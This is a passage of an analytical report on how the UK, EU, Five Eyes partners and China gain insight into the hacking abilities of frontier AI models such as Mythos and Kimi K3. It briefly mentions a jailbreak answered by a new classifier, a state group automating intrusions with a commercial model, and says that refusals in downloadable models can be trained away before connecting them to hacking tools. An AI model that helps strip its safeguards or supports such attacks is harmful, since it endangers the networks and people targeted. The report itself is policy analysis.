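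Delaying the British also hurts American defenders because, with CAISI's publications halted, UK AISI's reports were among the few independent sources on new American models that people without a security clearance could read.

If UK AISI had to wait for access to the model, British ministers would at first depend on whatever the American centre chose to tell them. British officials could not check the centre's findings until they had the model themselves.

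### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber defence agencies jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) lists six signatories, two of them American. One of the Americans was Nick Andersen of CISA, which had received full access to Mythos Preview only about twelve days earlier.

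The agencies call their partnership "deep and transparent", but the warning is weak evidence that they share what they know about particular models. It names no model, test or source. It advises organizations to install fixes faster, take unnecessary systems off the internet, replace unsupported software, control who can log in and rehearse for a break-in, and the agencies acknowledge that none of this is new. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* observed that the warning matched what public experts had been saying for months. By then Anthropic and UK AISI had each published results on Mythos Preview and OpenAI had begun briefing the allies, so the six officials could have written the warning without secret test results from the NSA.

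The warning was a good forecast. CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of the restricted models would be widely available within a year. The following month, the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can now download, completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, though not reliably.

Better evidence of sharing comes from December, when the NSA told Britain's NCSC enough about the encryption weaknesses for British experts to judge the discovery valid. The public knows about that briefing because a British official mentioned it. There may have been many other briefings, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand may have been told as much as Britain or less.

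### The European Union

Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that in May 2026 European governments were asking for access to models like Mythos for their own security testing. Nothing yet entitled them to it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information from a developer and evaluate its model, including through access to the source code, and a developer that refuses can face a large fine. But those powers only began to apply on August 2, 2026.

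The powers also belong to the Commission, not to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. ENISA mostly advises and coordinates national authorities, which handle cyber defence. To learn what a Mythos model can do, ENISA would need Anthropic to invite it to test the model or the AI Office to share its findings.

Developers have a reason to be more open with UK AISI than with the EU's AI Office. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, AI companies hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI can't fine a company or block a release, so a developer risks less by showing it a dangerous model. Disclosure theory predicts this pattern, which means the EU's legal powers may make voluntary access harder to get. RUSI also points out that the EU's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access"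 but doesn't define the term.

The AI Act is least useful for the models that matter most to a cyber agency. It covers models that a company puts on the European market. It probably doesn't cover a model offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was, or one that a company never releases. If the US government forbade foreign access to a model already on sale in Europe, the developer might have to break either American or European rules, or withdraw the model.

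That conflict nearly arose in June. On June 2, the day President Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos. RUSI describes this as partly an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut every foreign national off from its two newest models. President Macron met Dario Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian soon afterwards, but RUSI reports the meetings there produced nothing conclusive.

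*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the order "in over 99% of cases". A European agency with only an ordinary account could therefore learn less than before about what the model could do.

### China

China's best-documented way of learning what companies know about software flaws is a regulation that took effect on September 1, 2021. A company that supplies software or network equipment in China must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The ministry passes the reports to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency response team. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced a route from that team to the Ministry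 of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations. Microsoft concluded in 2022 that the rule probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days.

The regulation covers flaws, not the abilities of AI models. If a Chinese developer's model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, the text encourages the developer to tell the ministry but does not clearly require it. In practice the ministry may expect more than the text requires. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool that much of the world's software uses, and reported it to the tool's maintainers. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

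The rule could also inform Beijing of flaws that American developers discover. Suppose that Mythos finds a flaw in a router that its maker sells in China, and that the maker needs 90 days after Anthropic's report to fix it. A maker that followed the regulation to the letter would tell the ministry within two days, so Chinese officials would know of the flaw for at least 88 days before customers had a fix. This is an inference from the rule, not a documented case, but a company like Anthropic that reports thousands of flaws has to take the risk into account.

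Other Chinese laws give the state information about the AI companies themselves. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to assess its security and register their algorithms with the internet regulator, and inspectors can ask them to explain their training data. These reviews focus on political and other forbidden content. The rules exempt models not offered to the public, so they don't require a developer to report a strong internal model. However, a 2017 law obliges organisations to help with state intelligence work, and the Ministry of State Security could presumably use it to ask for a company's hacking tests or a version of its model without safeguards.

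Outsiders can only infer whether the ministry does so. It may have staff inside the leading laboratories, or it may know less about them than the NSA knows about Anthropic. Disputes between American agencies are at least partly visible because officials talk to reporters and companies sue the government. Such disputes in Beijing rarely become public, so the lack of public evidence of them doesn't show that Chinese offices share information any better.

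The simplest way for Chinese officials to learn about American models is to use them. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and its own scaffolding. The group learned how the model performed against real networks, which Anthropic could not have tested, though Anthropic could also observe the group's activity.

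On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company that collects enough answers to do this also learns in detail what the American model can do, except where the model refused to answer. Many of those refusals would concern hacking.

A government would learn far more by stealing a model. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. A state that stole the weights could test the model without limits, which no American agreement with UK AISI is publicly known to allow.

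American officials have the same problem with Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, responded to the Five Eyes warning by claiming that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI. Public tests don't support "weeks", since CAISI and UK AISI had both found Chinese models to be months behind. But those tests cover only models that Chinese companies have shown to outsiders, and Garbarino may have heard something about the others in a closed briefing.

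### Models that anyone can download

A government that can't get Mythos can still download Kimi K3. If the model refuses to write exploits, the government's staff can usually train the refusals away with a modest number of examples. They can then connect it to hacking tools and have it attack a copy of their tax office's network as many times as they can afford.

A government can also use these tests to estimate what the closed models it can't get are able to do. CyberScoop puts open models six to eight months behind the leading American companies. If that is right, and task lengths double every 4.7 months as UK AISI estimated in February, the best closed models can complete hacking tasks about 2.4 to 3.3 times as long as the best open models can (2^(6/4.7) to 2^(8/4.7)). A small country could use that as a rough guide when planning its defences, but it would probably be too low, since Mythos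 Preview beat the trend and the companies have stronger unreleased models.

Having the weights does not close the elicitation gap, because a government also needs the hardware to run the model and the time to test it repeatedly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640 gigabytes. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its company network. If a government's machines handled 2,000 tokens a second, one attempt could take almost 14 hours and ten could take nearly six days. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of UK AISI's ten attempts, so an agency that stopped after one attempt would most likely have seen it fail.

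Skill in using a model is harder to buy than access to one. The Chinese group's operation in 2025 used a model that thousands of other customers could also use, and the group's custom scaffolding seems to have made much of the difference. RUSI argues that the debate about access to closed models has distracted governments from scaffolding, infrastructure and the skill of operators. The criticism is fair, but RUSI accepts that closed models still have an advantage in the hardest exploitation work, and good scaffolding may not make up for that advantage.

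Several countries are trying to build their own models. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Latin America has Latam-GPT. Others build on Chinese models, as Singapore's national programme does with Alibaba's Qwen. None of these is likely to match the best American models soon, but the people who build them learn how training and elicitation work. A government that employs some of those people would be better able to judge what an American developer tells it.

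UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so a government new to testing doesn't have to write its own. That government still has to build realistic networks for the model to attack, and it needs people who understand both hacking and language models to read the transcripts.
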